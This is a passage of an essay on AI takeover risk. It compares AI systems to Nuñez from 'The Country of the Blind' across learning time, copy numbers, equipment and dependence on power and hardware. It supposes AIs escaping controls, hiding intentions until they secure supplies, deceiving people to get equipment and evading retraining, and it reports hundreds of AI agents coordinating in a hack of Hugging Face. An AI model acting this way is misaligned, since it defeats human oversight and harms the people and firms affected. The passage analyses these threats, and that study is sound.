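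In at least one respect, AI systems have more *time to learn* than Nuñez did. A developer can let a system fail thousands of times in private before any customer sees it, and every copy benefits from what it learned. Sceptics reply that many skills can't be learned from records. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, who thinks that even AI research involves many skills that take real-world experience to learn. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the worry that AI would need millions of examples of every job, which might take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages will slow an intelligence explosion but probably won't stop it.

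Taking power is harder to practise, because a failed revolt warns the other side. Nuñez got only one attempt. If people caught an AI trying to escape its controls, they might remove its access to the outside world, so it would have a strong reason to wait until it was nearly sure to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about people's mistakes for a similar reason: people who lose control of a superintelligence may not get another try.

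Nuñez's lack of *numbers* is the handicap that AI escapes most easily, because anyone with the files and enough computers can copy a system. Suppose a company can run 10,000 copies that each work ten times as fast as a person. An employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so copies that never stop would do the work of 420,000 employees (10,000 × 10 × 168/40). In July 2026, around 700 OpenAI agents helped break into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a coordinated effort lasting several days.

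Large numbers of copies can therefore act together without anyone asking them to. They add less in judgement than in labour, though, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging the guesses of *N* copies is only as good as averaging the guesses of

*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent advisers. With 10,000 copies and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about ten advisers. A trick that fools one copy may fool them all, too. Nor would copies necessarily be loyal to one another, since a system that wanted power for itself would have a rival in every copy.

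AI only partly shares Nuñez's lack of *equipment*. It can use software tools and computer networks immediately. It has no factories, vehicles or weapons of its own, so it would have to hire, persuade or deceive people who have them, or take control of machines that are already connected. *Resources for Chapter 6*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists "How can AI threaten us when it’s stuck inside a computer?" among the questions that the chapter "We'd Lose" answers. Being stuck inside a computer is less of an obstacle than it was when Cegłowski gave his talk, because computers now direct far more of what happens in the world.

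### Electricity, hardware and permission

AI systems are weakest on *independence*. Nuñez lasted two days without food, but a computer stops as soon as it loses power. Its chips wear out within years, and replacements depend on mines, chemical plants and factories in many countries. An AI that killed or alienated the people who run these would soon be in trouble unless it had another way to run them. The conquistadors, by comparison, could live off the food and labour of the peoples they conquered.

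Developers can also retrain an AI without its consent until it no longer has an ability or an aim that they dislike. The village doctor proposes a similar change to Nuñez, the removal of his eyes, but Nuñez leaves before the operation. On the other hand, Nuñez has to eat every day, while a stored copy of an AI needs no electricity and could lie unused for years, then work again as soon as somebody ran it.

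These dependencies protect people only while they know that something is wrong and are willing to act. People would willingly give electricity, chips and permission to an AI that seemed useful and obedient. This is why the off switch does not reassure Yudkowsky and Soares. Their argument still requires the AI to hide its intentions until it has secured its own supplies, and nobody has measured how intelligent a system would have to be to do that.

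People could also give up their stronger position gradually. A firm that lets AI make most of its decisions can in principle switch the system off, but it would then have to find staff who still know how to do the work, while its competitors kept using AI. If enough firms, hospitals and armies became this dependent, people and machines would need each other about equally. People could then lose the practical power to refuse without any AI having outwitted them.
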